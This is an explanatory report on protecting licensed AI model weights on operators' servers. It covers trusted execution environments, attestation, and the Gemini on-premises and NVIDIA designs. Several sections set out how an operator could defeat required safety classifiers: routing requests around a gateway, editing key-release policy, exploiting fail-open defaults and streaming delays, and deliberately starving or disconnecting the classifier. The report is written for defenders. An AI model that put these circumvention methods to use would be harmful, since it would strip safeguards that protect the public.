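# How operators could strip or circumvent required safeguards around licensed model weights

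## Licensed weights on another party's servers

A trained large language model consists mostly of its weights, a very long list of numbers. Anyone who has the weights in readable form and enough processors can run the model. AI companies usually keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control and sell access over the internet. Some also license the weights to run elsewhere, either in a cloud company's data centre or on the premises of a customer whose data may not leave the building. The licence can require safeguards to run alongside the model, such as usage limits, logs, and programs that block dangerous requests, but the AI company then depends on someone else's machines to run them.

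Running licensed weights on another party's servers involves three parties. The licensor owns the model and sets the conditions for running it, the operator runs the servers, and the end user sends prompts and reads the answers. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI developer Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), describes what each party wants. The licensor wants to keep the weights secret from the operator and the end user. The end user wants to keep prompts and answers secret from the licensor and the operator. The operator wants to host the service and assure the other two that it cannot see the weights, prompts or answers.

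These wishes fit together well when the operator is a cloud company with no use for the model itself, but less well when a customer runs the model in its own server room. The operator and end user are then the same organisation, so the people who might want an unfiltered answer also control the power, network, disks and settings. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force's description of how one computer can check another, already lists protecting a machine learning model as a use case and counts the customer among the possible attackers.

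The licensor controls the weights until it delivers them, approves the software that will run them, and, if it is careful, controls the key that decrypts them. To run the model, the processor has to multiply prompts by the weights. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged these methods too immature for models of this size, so the weights must be readable somewhere inside the operator's machine.

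### Safeguards outside the weights

To protect a model, developers train it to refuse some requests, which changes the weights, and surround it with other programs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a typical combination of a safety-trained model, input filters, output filters and content monitors. Many of the filters are safety classifiers, which are separate models that read a prompt or an answer and determine whether to block it. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes classifiers that check both inputs and outputs for harmful content, especially about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

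A request to a protected model might pass through a gateway that counts it against a usage limit, then a classifier, then the model, then a second classifier, and leave an entry in a log. The model runs the same way without the other stages, so each safeguard covers only the traffic routed through it. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a classifier for suspected child abuse imagery that Google runs in front of Anthropic's models, which filters the images in requests but not the models' outputs. A second copy of the same weights, started on a machine with no gateway in front of it, would have no filter, limit or log.

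According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to a model's capability, a developer that hosts a model itself can monitor usage, impose rate limits, revoke access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model. It can do none of this with a copy of the weights that somebody else has downloaded. The copy keeps its trained refusals, but whoever holds it can alter or remove them by fine-tuning the model (training it further).

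That argument concerns weights published for anyone to download. A licence adds some protection through a contract, an identifiable counterparty and perhaps an audit. But an operator that holds unencrypted licensed weights has the same technical ability to remove safeguards as someone who downloaded them. If the licensor wants more than a promise, it has to ensure that the weights can be read only inside a program that also contains the safeguards.

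### A protected launch

The hardware for protecting licensed weights on another party's servers is the trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor whose memory and running code are shielded from the machine's administrator. Current server processors can shield a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, which is then called a confidential virtual machine. Ordinarily the hypervisor, the program that manages virtual machines, can read everything inside them. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, explains that the chip encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key the hypervisor never has, and detects attempts to swap or replay pages of that memory. Intel's equivalent is TDX.

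A launch begins when the licensor encrypts the weights on its own systems and sends them to the operator. The operator can store them on ordinary disks because they are useless without the key. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) proposes packing the weights in encrypted container images, the format companies already use to ship cloud software.

The operator then starts the confidential virtual machine, and the hardware keeps a record of what it loads. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of code or data: a short, fixed-length value that anyone can compute from a file, while nobody can feasibly construct a different file that gives the same value. In measured boot, each layer of software hashes the next one before starting it. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a chip with built-in start-up code that measures the bootloader, after which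 the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel. The hardware folds all these hashes into one running value, by the rule

new value = H(old value || H(data))

where H is the hash function and || means writing two values one after the other. Osborn and Challener (2013) describe this rule for the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in many computers. Software cannot write to the chip's register directly. It can only extend it, so the final value stands for one particular sequence of items.

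A toy example shows the effect. Let H(n) be the remainder when n is divided by 97, written with two digits, and let the register start at 00. The machine loads three items, whose contents are 4021 (firmware), 7350 (a program containing the model server and the safety classifier) and 1188 (a settings file). In a second run, somebody has changed the middle item from 7350 to 7351.

| Item loaded | H(data), approved | Register, approved | H(data), altered | Register, altered |
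|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 44 | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| Server and classifier | 75 | 13 | 76 | 14 |
| Settings | 24 | 63 | 24 | 66 |

In the approved run, the second step joins 44 and 75 into 4475, which leaves a remainder of 13. The third joins 13 and 24 into 1324, which leaves 63. In the altered run, the final value is 66 even though the settings file is untouched, because the earlier change carries forward. Loading the approved settings before the approved program would also change the final value, to 58. The toy function is useless for security because a program with the content 7447 would also leave a remainder of 75 and go unnoticed. AMD's chips use SHA-384, which produces 384-bit values, and nobody knows a practical way to find such a substitute for it. The chips also mix in the memory address, type and permissions of each page, so the same code at another address gives a different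 result.

Once the running value is complete, the virtual machine requests an attestation report from the processor. The hardware signs this report, which contains the measurement, the firmware version and some platform settings. The report can also include a few bytes supplied by the requester. A verifier, here a service that the licensor runs, can send a random number beforehand and check for it in those bytes. If the number is there, the report is fresh, meaning that the hardware made it for this exchange and nobody is replaying an old one.

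The verifier then traces the report's signature through a chain of certificates to the chip maker and checks that none have been revoked. This establishes only that a genuine chip signed the report, so the verifier must also check the contents. Most importantly, the measurement must match a reference value that the licensor approved in advance. The report must also show that the firmware is recent enough and that debug mode is off, because debug mode would let an administrator inspect or alter the protected program.

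The licensor has to compute the reference value from the approved software, which is difficult. Asad and colleagues note that a timestamp embedded in a program, or a compiler whose output varies slightly each time, is enough to prevent a match. *SoK* (2025), a survey of confidential virtual machines in public clouds, separates components whose measurements outsiders can reproduce from closed-source ones whose measurements they cannot. For a closed-source component, the licensor can check only that the value hasn't changed since last time, and has no independent way to learn what the value represents.

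In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the program inside the TEE includes a fresh public key in its attestation report. If everything matches, the key service uses that public key to encrypt the decryption key for the weights, then sends the result across the operator's network. Only the program can recover the decryption key, which it uses to decrypt the weights in protected memory before it starts answering requests. An altered program can start on the operator's machine, but its measurement is wrong, so it receives no key and can't decrypt the weights.

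The security of the weights depends heavily on where the key service runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the cloud provider's own key service the most convenient choice, but note that the provider could technically use it to decrypt the weights, as could anyone who gained the right to edit the service's access policy. Running the service on the licensor's machines avoids this but takes more engineering. For the most dangerous models, they follow a report by the research organisation RAND in proposing that the TEE itself generate and hold the key.

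The graphics processor (GPU) also belongs inside the boundary, because it does most of a model's arithmetic and needs the weights to do so. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a current arrangement in which the GPU starts in a confidential mode and the hardware encrypts its links to the processor and to other GPUs. The verifier then needs a report from the Intel processor and another from the NVIDIA GPU. Checking separate reports from several components together is called composite attestation.

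The reference design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe protects secrets but does not include a classifier. The program in its trusted execution environment (TEE) is a generic loader that decrypts a model and runs it. A licensor that also wants to enforce safeguards must put them in the measured program and ensure that no request can reach the model without passing through them. The approved measurement then covers both the model server and its safeguards, so an operator who removes the classifier changes the measurement and can no longer get the decryption key.

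### What a valid report proves

A valid report proves that a genuine chip of a certain kind, with a certain firmware version, loaded a certain set of bytes, and that the software inside supplied certain data when it requested the report. Asad and colleagues caution that it proves little else. A measurement identifies a program but does not show that the program is safe or effective. The report will still be valid if the approved build contains a hidden back door or a classifier that misses half of what it should catch.

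The attestation report also doesn't cover later behaviour, because it describes the state at launch. If an attacker exploits a bug an hour later, the report that the chip signed stays the same. Birkholz and colleagues accept that some gap always remains between the report and the machine's current state, since a machine can change state the moment after it reports. Requesting reports more often narrows the gap only for things that the hardware measures again.

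A launch measurement may not cover all the software that a machine runs. On AMD's chips, a typical measurement covers the firmware, the kernel, the initial files and the kernel's start-up options, but not file systems that the machine mounts later or code that it downloads. A classifier stored on a disk mounted later could change without changing the measurement, unless the measured software contains a hash of the disk and checks the disk against it. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes another remedy, in which the kernel logs each file it loads with a hash and extends a separate register as it goes. The verifier must then judge every entry in the log. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) distinguishes four levels of attestation, from the processor at the bottom to services and applications at the top. The required safeguards are applications, so a check of only the lower levels does not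 cover them.

A report also does not establish how one machine connects to others. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) explains that attestation establishes an environment's properties, but a further step must tie them to the endpoint that receives the client's data. Usually, the report includes a hash of the connection's public key for this purpose. Components need to be tied together too, because valid reports from a processor and a GPU do not by themselves show that the two chips are in the same server. A chip may also be genuine but not covered by the licence. Birkholz and colleagues draw a comparison with a company that wants only its own laptops on its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. AMD's reports can identify the individual chip, but cloud providers may use an alternative signing key that leaves out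 the chip's identity.

Some required safeguards need more than secrecy and the right code. A classifier can run entirely inside the TEE, but a daily request limit needs a clock, and Birkholz and colleagues observe that many TEEs have only an untrusted outside clock (AMD's newer processors add secure timekeeping). The limit also needs a count that survives restarts, since the operator can restart the machine at will. Logs have to cross the operator's network, where the operator can drop them. The licensor can have the program stop answering until the licensor's server confirms receipt, but then a network fault will also stop the service.

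### Everything outside the TEE in hostile hands

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker controls every machine in the system, including the one that hosts the TEE, as well as the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. The attacker could be an intruder, a dishonest employee or the operator itself, and the design is the same in each case because each party treats the others as threats. This assumption is right for licensed weights, since the operator has all of that control from the first day without breaking into anything.

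Confidential computing offers more modest protection than is often assumed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic adopt the goal of the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, which wants to make access by a machine's owner "not an economically or logically viable attack". Whether an attack is economically viable depends on the value of the target, so one that is too expensive for a hospital's records may be well worth the expense for the weights of a leading model.

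AMD's design is meant to protect against a hostile hypervisor, but it assumes that whoever has physical access to the machine won't tamper with the chip or its connections to memory. Asad and colleagues remark that in a cloud the same company usually runs the hypervisor and houses the machine, so it is distrusted in one role and trusted in the other. A large cloud provider with many customers and a reputation to lose may deserve that trust, but there is much less reason to trust a customer that keeps the server on its own premises and has a reason to want the safeguards gone. AMD also excludes some side-channel leaks, in which information escapes through timing, memory traffic or power use, and NVIDIA publishes its own exclusions.

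Pattern Labs and Anthropic classify the remaining risks by source. Systemic risks are inherent in the components that everyone relies on: a flaw in the processor's isolation, a side channel, a fault in the GPU's confidential mode, tampering at the supplier, or a broken cipher. For example, Asad and colleagues report that researchers used software alone to extract the secret from which one generation of AMD processors derives its signing keys, which is enough to forge attestation reports. A licensor has to wait for the manufacturer to fix such flaws, but it can watch for disclosures and refuse keys to machines with old firmware.

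Introduced risks come from whoever builds the system, even if every component works as its maker intended. The builder may allow the weights to decrypt in debug mode, give too many people the right to edit the key service's policy, or forget to withdraw access from a decommissioned TEE program with a known flaw. If the operator alone compiles the program, the licensor cannot be sure that nobody added a way to copy the weights out. A build process that both sides can repeat to get identical files solves this problem. Most introduced risks are easier to exploit than a flaw in silicon, and the licensor can fix most of them, so they are a good place to start an audit.

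### Four questions for each case

A licensor needs to know four things to act on a failure of such a system. The first is which assumption failed. It may have been that every request passes through the filter, that the measurement covers everything that matters, or that nobody opens the server. The second is what access the failure required. The right to change one setting is far more common than administrator access to the host, and physical possession of the machine is a third kind of access. The third is whether attestation would reveal the failure. Removing a classifier changes the measurement if the classifier was part of it, but a forged report looks exactly like a good one. The fourth is what would fix the failure. Sometimes a change to the program or the key policy is enough, but other failures require new hardware or leave the licensor with only the contract and its choice of whom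 to license.

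## Gemini on customer-owned servers and NVIDIA's reference design

Google already runs Gemini, its main family of AI models, on servers in its customers' buildings through Google Distributed Cloud, a version of its cloud software that works outside its own data centres. *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* (Shirodkar, 2025) announced the product for organisations that have to keep their data on site. In August 2025, SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* reported that an air-gapped version, which has no network connection to the outside world, was generally available and a connected version was in preview. Early customers included several Singaporean government agencies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI.

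For the connected version, the customer buys a Dell server with eight NVIDIA GPUs that matches Google's specification, and a Google technician visits to install the software. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, Google supplies and manages the software, and the customer is responsible for the hardware. The model (Gemini 2.5 Flash in the documented release) runs inside confidential virtual machines, which continually attest to Google through a "heartbeat" sent over the internet. If the heartbeat stops for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it returns.

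### Cirrascale's offer

In April 2026, the cloud company Cirrascale announced that it would offer Gemini on hardware that Google does not own. VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) is based on an interview with Dave Driggers, Cirrascale's chief executive. He described a Google-certified Dell server that Cirrascale or the customer owns, that can be kept on either's premises, and that can run without a connection to the internet or Google. The preview began immediately, and Cirrascale expected general availability in June or July.

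Driggers said the model stays entirely in volatile memory, so switching the server off erases the model. He also said any violation of the confidential-computing protections turns the machine off and leaves a marker in it, and the machine then has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google.

Google's public statements are narrower. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* says that confidential virtual machines and attestation protect weights and prompts in use. Google documents a shutdown when the heartbeat fails but does not mention a tamper marker. TechIntelPro's *Cirrascale Brings Gemini On-Premises via Google Distributed Cloud* (2026) reproduces a press release that includes a supportive quote from a Google vice-president but mentions neither the marker nor memory-only weights. Google's specification for the connected server includes drives that store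 data for the confidential virtual machines. If Cirrascale's server is similar, Driggers may have meant that only the readable weights are confined to memory, while an encrypted copy is stored on disk.

Keeping readable weights only in memory stops a thief who removes the disks or carries the server away. It does little to stop an operator that wants unfiltered answers, because the operator will keep the machine running. VentureBeat concluded that even physical possession of the server does not give access to the model, a stronger claim than NVIDIA's own account of its technology, described below.

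It is also unclear how attestation works when Cirrascale's server is offline. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026), published on the day of Cirrascale's announcement, describes an air-gapped product on Google-supplied hardware and a connected product on the customer's own hardware. Cirrascale advertises both connected and fully air-gapped deployments. The two accounts are compatible if Google can supply hardware without owning it, or if Cirrascale has a special arrangement. In either case, a heartbeat cannot reach Google across an air gap, so something on site has to decide whether the virtual machine may have the key, and an auditor should ask who controls it.

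### Safety filters in the public documents

The clearest reference to safety filters in these deployments is in Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms*. Under these terms, a customer that disables or modifies safety filters, or tells Google to do so, "if permitted by the Generative AI Service", is solely responsible for the output. The clause allows for filters that a customer can change, but does not name them or any that are fixed.

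For Gemini in Google's own cloud, Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* lists a non-configurable filter that blocks prohibited content, usually child sexual abuse material. Google's guides to the on-premises versions have no such entry. The sample requests to a local Gemini server in *Create and manage endpoints* contain no safety settings, and neither the *Generative AI overview* for the air-gapped product nor Cirrascale's page for its offer mentions filters. SiliconANGLE reported "built-in safety tools", but described them as a way for enterprises to detect harmful content and improve their own compliance.

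Google may well include the same fixed filter inside the confidential virtual machine, but its public documents don't establish this or show where a filter would run, which matters as much as whether one exists.

The usage controls the companies advertise mostly serve the customer. Google's gateway for on-premises models sets quotas so that important applications get enough capacity, and it logs every call for the customer's auditors. Cirrascale's management software lets administrators give some users priority and allocate tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) by role. Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* (2025) promotes a flat licence per server with no limits or tracking. A licensor that wanted to cap a customer's total use would need a separate control.

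Google does not license Gemini's weights to its air-gapped customers. Its terms provide the model only as a service within a system that Google operates, and forbid customers from downloading any part of it. But the weights are on the customer's site, so the technical problem is the same as with licensed weights. The terms also require customers to restrict physical and digital access to the models and to report breaches, and Google can suspend a customer that does not comply.

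### Who controls what in NVIDIA's design

NVIDIA's *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Virtual Machines*, last updated in June 2026, is a much more detailed design for the same situation. A companion design covers Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction*, the aim is to let vendors deploy frontier models in environments that customers control, without either side seeing the other's secrets. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* names Dell and the AI company SpaceXAI as users of the underlying technology on customers' premises.

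The design follows the key-release sequence described in the previous section. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* assigns each component to a party. The guest image is all the software the confidential virtual machine starts from, including its operating system and model server.

| Component | Who controls it | What it determines |
|---|---|---|
| Guest image | Licensor | Which model server and safeguards run beside the weights |
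| Key-release policy | Licensor writes it, a key-release authority applies it | Which measurements receive the key |
| Request gateway | Application developer, under the customer's data policy | Who may send requests, and what happens to prompts on the way |
| Host | Operator | Firmware, network, storage, power, and whether the virtual machine starts at all |

NVIDIA distinguishes seven parties, but a bank that runs the model in its own server room could be the data owner, the operator, the application developer and the end user at once. It might also run the key service. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* has the licensor load its keys and release policy into a key manager on the customer's premises. If the bank's staff administer that key manager and can edit the policy, they can approve a different guest image.

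The Kubernetes version has a similar weak point. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* for Kubernetes gives the licensor control of the approved measurements. But in NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* for Kubernetes, the operator and the supplier of the confidential-computing software register the reference values. An operator that can register any value could add the measurement of an image with no classifier, and the key service would then release the key to that image. The licensor can prevent this by signing the reference values and having the key service reject unsigned ones, as long as the operator cannot change that rule. It is safer still for the licensor to run the key service.

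The design is stricter about the guest image. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* makes the licensor responsible for hardening it. The example in NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* disables remote login and provides no root shell (an administrator's command line), so the operator has no ordinary way to log in after launch and stop a classifier.

### What the design excludes

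NVIDIA's design protects against a host administrator reading the virtual machine's memory, an intruder copying unencrypted weights from a disk, and anyone taking keys from ordinary storage or attaching standard debugging tools. These are the easiest routes for an operator with full control of the host, so blocking them is a substantial gain.

NVIDIA explicitly excludes side-channel and physical attacks. This exclusion matters most when the customer keeps the server and can work on it unobserved for months.

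Vulnerable inference code is another exclusion. The model server has to process text, images and files from users, and a bug in that processing could let an attacker use a crafted request to run code inside the virtual machine. That code could read the weights or skip the classifier, and the attestation report from launch would still be valid. The customer is well placed to find such bugs because it can send the server as many requests as it likes. The licensor can reduce the risk by keeping the model server small, testing it heavily and refusing keys to versions with known flaws.

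NVIDIA also excludes a compromised attestation or key-release administrator. On a customer's premises, this administrator may be an employee who follows the customer's instructions, so the compromise wouldn't require an outside attacker. Attestation can't detect this, because the administrator decides which reports are valid. The licensor would have to audit the validation policy and the record of released keys, or keep the customer's staff out of that role.

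A malicious guest image is mainly a concern for the customer. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* notes that infrastructure providers cannot assume a model owner's software is harmless. NVIDIA expects most parties to rely on signed and measured builds, but accepts that some deployments will need a source review or a third-party audit. An outside auditor is safer for the licensor than the customer's own engineers, who could use what they learn about the classifier to find prompts it misses.

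The operator can always switch off the server, block its network or refuse to start the virtual machine. None of these actions exposes the weights, but if a safeguard depends on an outside service and the model keeps answering when it cannot reach that service, the operator can remove the safeguard by blocking the network.

### One request, two placements

Suppose an employee of the customer asks the model how to make a virus more transmissible, and the licence requires a classifier to block such requests. In NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, a request first reaches a gateway outside the virtual machine. The gateway checks the caller's identity and forwards approved traffic to the model server inside the virtual machine. The licensor could require that the classifier run at the gateway or be built into the guest image.

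If the classifier is in the guest image, the gateway forwards the prompt to the virtual machine, where the classifier reads it and returns a refusal, so the model never processes it. If the operator sends the prompt directly to the virtual machine, the same classifier reads it, as long as the licensor has built the image with no other path to the model. An image without the classifier would not receive the key.

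If the classifier runs at the gateway, the employee gets the same refusal as long as everyone uses the gateway as intended. But the gateway is ordinary software that the customer controls. An administrator can turn the classifier off or route the request around it, and the virtual machine will receive a normal request and answer it.

| Event | Classifier in the measured image | Classifier at the customer's gateway |
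|---|---|---|
| Normal use | Blocks the request | Blocks the request |
| Operator sends the request around the gateway | Still blocks it | Model answers |
| Operator removes the classifier | Measurement changes, so no key | Measurement stays the same, so the key service releases the key |
| Licensor improves the classifier | Needs a new image, a new reference value and a restart | Customer has to install the update |
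| Classifier blocks legitimate work | Customer has to ask the licensor for a change | Customer can adjust it immediately |

The gateway arrangement fails because it depends on every request passing through the gateway. An operator with permission to change the gateway or its network route can defeat it without access to the protected memory. Attestation does not reveal the change because the guest image is still the one the licensor approved.

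NVIDIA's design includes a confidentiality rule that would close this gap. Any component with access to readable prompts or responses must be inside the attested boundary, and this would include a classifier because it has to read prompts. But a customer may see no harm in letting its own gateway read its own prompts, so the licensor should make the classifier's location a separate condition of the licence.

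If the classifier has to run on another machine, perhaps because several models share it, the licensor can put the gateway in a separate TEE and have the model server accept requests only from a gateway with a valid attestation report. Requests that bypass the gateway would then fail. The licensor would have to maintain reference values for both machines and make sure that neither accepts an unapproved replacement for the other.

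With the required classifier in the image, the customer can still use its own gateway to add stricter filters, for instance to stop staff from entering personal data. But it can't loosen the licensor's rules there, provided that the measurement covers the classifier's settings as well as its code.

### The effect of an air gap

The heartbeat in the connected version of Gemini could also serve as a remote off switch. If Google discovered a serious flaw in a safeguard, it could stop approving the affected software, and the virtual machines would shut down after about half an hour. Google's documentation does not describe this use. The off switch would work against a hostile operator only if the timer ran inside the protected software and used a clock the operator could not slow.

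Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped racks* describes a system that needs no connection to Google and can stay disconnected "in perpetuity", so Google cannot send it a stop order or a new classifier over a network. The on-site key service also has only the information that someone has brought to it. NVIDIA advises air-gapped sites to store the reference measurements for their GPUs in advance, and its *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes an on-premises service that stores them with information about revoked certificates.

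Stored information goes out of date. Suppose a site refreshes it every 90 days, and NVIDIA revokes a GPU's certificate the day after a refresh because an attacker has extracted the GPU's signing key. The site's verifier would keep accepting reports forged with that key for another 89 days. The licensor could make the stored information expire after a week instead, but then a late delivery would stop the model, which a hospital or a defence ministry may not accept.

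The air gap also prevents live monitoring. A classifier checks one request or conversation at a time, but some misuse can be detected only across many, such as when a user rewords a blocked question until an answer gets through. On an air-gapped server, the logs that would show these patterns stay with the customer, who may be the one misusing the model. NVIDIA's design denies the licensor access to operational logs even on connected servers, to protect the customer's data. A connected server could still report something less revealing, such as the number of blocked requests, if both sides agreed.

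A classifier in the measured image needs no connection, so it works behind an air gap, but any workaround users find will keep working until somebody installs a new version. Driggers said that Cirrascale's server has to connect to Google, possibly over a private line, to load a new model. For customers that can never allow a connection, Cirrascale would replace the whole server with one that holds the new version.

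The licensor can also use these updates to install a better classifier, collect any agreed records and check for signs of tampering. A customer that is happy with its current model, or has found a weakness in its classifier, has a reason to delay them. To prevent this, the licensor can build an expiry date into the measured software, so that the model stops unless someone brings a new signed approval to the site. This again requires a clock that the operator cannot turn back. The software must also erase the key and the readable weights when the approval expires, because refusing to release the key again does not stop a model that is already running.

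## Azure's content filter when the filter is down

A safety classifier sometimes crashes, runs slowly or loses its connection. Whoever writes the surrounding program has to decide whether a request that gets no result from the classifier is let through (failing open) or refused (failing closed). Both kinds of system behave the same while the classifier works, so a licensor that only tests whether dangerous requests get blocked won't learn which kind it is testing.

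Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for running OpenAI's models, lets requests through unfiltered when its content filter fails. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains that the service normally runs each prompt and answer through classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. It returns an error if a prompt breaks the rules, and it withholds or cuts short an answer that breaks them. But if the filter is "down or otherwise unable to complete the operation in time", the request completes without filtering. The response carries the usual success code, along with an error entry stating that the contents were not filtered. Microsoft advises developers to check for that entry.

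The April 2026 version of the page has this wording, and Microsoft's *Content filtering* already had it in October 2024, so the behaviour is a settled design choice. In the documented example, the check on the answer failed. The prompt may still have been checked, in which case only the answer went unfiltered.

According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, customers need approval to turn the filter off on purpose, only "managed customers" can apply for it, and in December 2025 it was not possible to become one. An outage also leaves answers unfiltered, without anyone's approval, and it may not be brief. One user on the Microsoft Tech Community forum reported that their filter result was always an error, although a list of banned words was blocking prompts as intended.

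### Why a provider would let the request through

Microsoft doesn't explain the choice on its page, but Google explains a similar one. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* covers Model Armor, an optional service that screens prompts and responses for Gemini. If Model Armor is unreachable, has an internal error or isn't available in the region, the platform continues without screening. Google Cloud says it built the integration for high availability during connection failures.

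Failing open roughly halves downtime if the model and the classifier each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently. A service that fails open is down only when the model is down, about 8.8 hours a year. If every answer needs both, the service works 0.999 × 0.999 = 99.8% of the time and is down about 17.5 hours a year. Most customers of a general-purpose filter want to keep their chatbot from insulting people, and many would accept a few unfiltered answers to avoid the extra downtime.

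When Azure's filter is down, the marker on unfiltered answers helps only if the customer's application checks for it and discards the text. *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, by the testing-software company Promptfoo, warns that a normal response with no sign of a block does not prove that Google's screening ran. Promptfoo recommends tracking skipped checks in the logs.

Neither arrangement gives much protection to a licensor whose model runs on an operator's servers, because the operator's own application receives the marker and the operator keeps the logs. An operator that wants unfiltered answers can use the marker to identify them.

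### Gateways with different defaults

Many companies send their AI traffic through a gateway that calls one or more outside checks. Whether a request is blocked by default when a check fails to run differs between gateways and sometimes within a single one. LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS* describes how LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, works with a check from Palo Alto Networks. By default, LiteLLM blocks the request if this check fails to run. An operator can instead have it let traffic through after timeouts, network faults, server errors and exceeded rate limits, with the response labelled "unscanned", but wrong credentials still cause a block. LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* covers a check from another security company, and there the default is to let the request through.

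Cisco's DefenseClaw, which inspects the prompts and tool use of AI coding agents, also fails open by default. Cisco's *Fail modes* describes separate settings for a gateway that does not respond and one that responds with nonsense, so changing one setting does not change the other. LiteLLM can run checks from Fiddler, a monitoring company, and it blocks requests if it cannot reach Fiddler's service. But if the service responds and a detector inside it fails to finish, the default is to let the request through. A system described as failing closed may therefore still let requests through when its classifier fails.

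LangWatch's *Guardrails* describes a gateway that fails closed for complete requests and responses, but not for streamed text. AISIX, a gateway from the software company API7, failed open by default until version 0.11.0, according to *Guardrail Behavior*.

| Product | Default when the check fails | Detail that a licensor could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI | Lets it through | The application has to look for the error marker |
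| LiteLLM with Palo Alto Networks | Blocks | The operator can choose to let temporary faults through |
| LiteLLM with Gray Swan | Lets it through | An unusable score counts as a failed check |
| Cisco DefenseClaw | Lets it through | Two settings control two kinds of failure |
| LangWatch | Blocks | Slow checks on streamed text always let it through |
| AISIX | Blocks, since version 0.11.0 | Some routes have no check that could fail |

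TrueFoundry's *AI Gateway Guardrails Overview* offers a middle option that blocks violations but lets requests through when the check fails to run properly. It suggests starting with logging only, then moving to the middle option, and enforcing fully when a customer needs strict compliance. A deployment that stops at the middle option will look finished because it blocks dangerous requests in every ordinary test.

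### Verdicts that arrive after the text

A classifier can also detect harmful text correctly but too late to keep the user from seeing it. Chat services usually stream an answer, showing each piece as the model produces it. By default, Azure holds back each chunk of text until it passes the filter. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes an alternative, the asynchronous filter, in which Azure sends text immediately and checks it in parallel. If the filter finds a violation, it stops the stream, and Microsoft guarantees that the filtering signal will arrive within about 1,000 characters of the offending passage. That is roughly 170 words of English, enough for a list of quantities or a short piece of working code.

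AWS has the same two modes. Its *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* warns that text sent in asynchronous mode before the scan completes may be inappropriate.

Microsoft has become less strict about who may use the asynchronous filter. Microsoft (2023) announced it as a feature for approved, trusted customers because its verdicts are delayed. By April 2026, it was open to all customers, though turning it on requires permission to change the filtering policy. AI SDK's developer help page *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream* lists it as a fix that some users found for slow, jerky output.

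Microsoft suggests that applications hide text already on the screen if the filter flags it late. This is reasonable for a writing assistant whose users mean no harm, but it does not stop an operator from saving the stream before the application hides anything.

When LangWatch's gateway streams text, it gives a check 50 milliseconds to approve each piece. If the check hasn't finished by then, the gateway sends the piece anyway, even if the customer has chosen to fail closed. LangWatch says it chose this deliberately because it considers stalling a user's stream worse than occasionally letting something through. Customers can add a check of the whole answer at the end of the stream, but it can only flag the answer because the user has already read it.

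### Routes without a check

AISIX checks chat messages but not the files that users upload or download through it, whatever the customer's settings for failures. A file goes through unchanged even if it contains a sentence that the gateway would refuse in a chat message. *Guardrail Behavior* adds that the usage records do not show this gap. The fields for check results are empty, so an auditor who searches the records for failed checks will find none.

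The other products have similar gaps:

- Azure's filter does not cover audio models such as Whisper, which turns speech into text. For AI agents, Microsoft notes that the agent's own safety rules completely replace the model's, and if they don't mention tool calls, nothing scans what the agent sends to its tools.
- TrueFoundry does not apply output checks to streamed responses, or any checks to speech and real-time requests.
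- Model Armor does not screen documents attached to a Gemini request unless the customer sends them to it separately.
- AISIX no longer scans the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. It used to do so on some routes by accident.

Failing closed fixes none of these cases, because it only applies when a check fails, and no check has failed here. A licensor needs a list of every route into and out of the model, including file uploads, audio, tool calls and batch jobs, and the approved software should refuse any route without a classifier. Developers also sometimes exempt traffic on purpose, which the next section covers.

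### When the failures are no longer random

A service that handles 10 million requests a day and times out on 0.1% of its checks lets 10,000 requests through unfiltered every day. If the failures are random, few of those requests will be dangerous. Suppose the classifier should block one request in 100,000, or 100 a day. A random 0.1% of those get through, which is one every ten days.

A persistent user can improve their odds by repeating a blocked request. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of a thousand does is 63%. The service can detect this fairly easily because a thousand blocked requests from one account stand out, and a limit on blocked requests would stop it.

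An operator can make the classifier fail deliberately, because it controls the network between the model and the classifier and decides how much processor time and memory the classifier gets. A classifier with too little capacity will run late, and one that is cut off from the network will not answer. For the requests the operator cares about, the failure rate can rise from 0.1% to nearly 100%.

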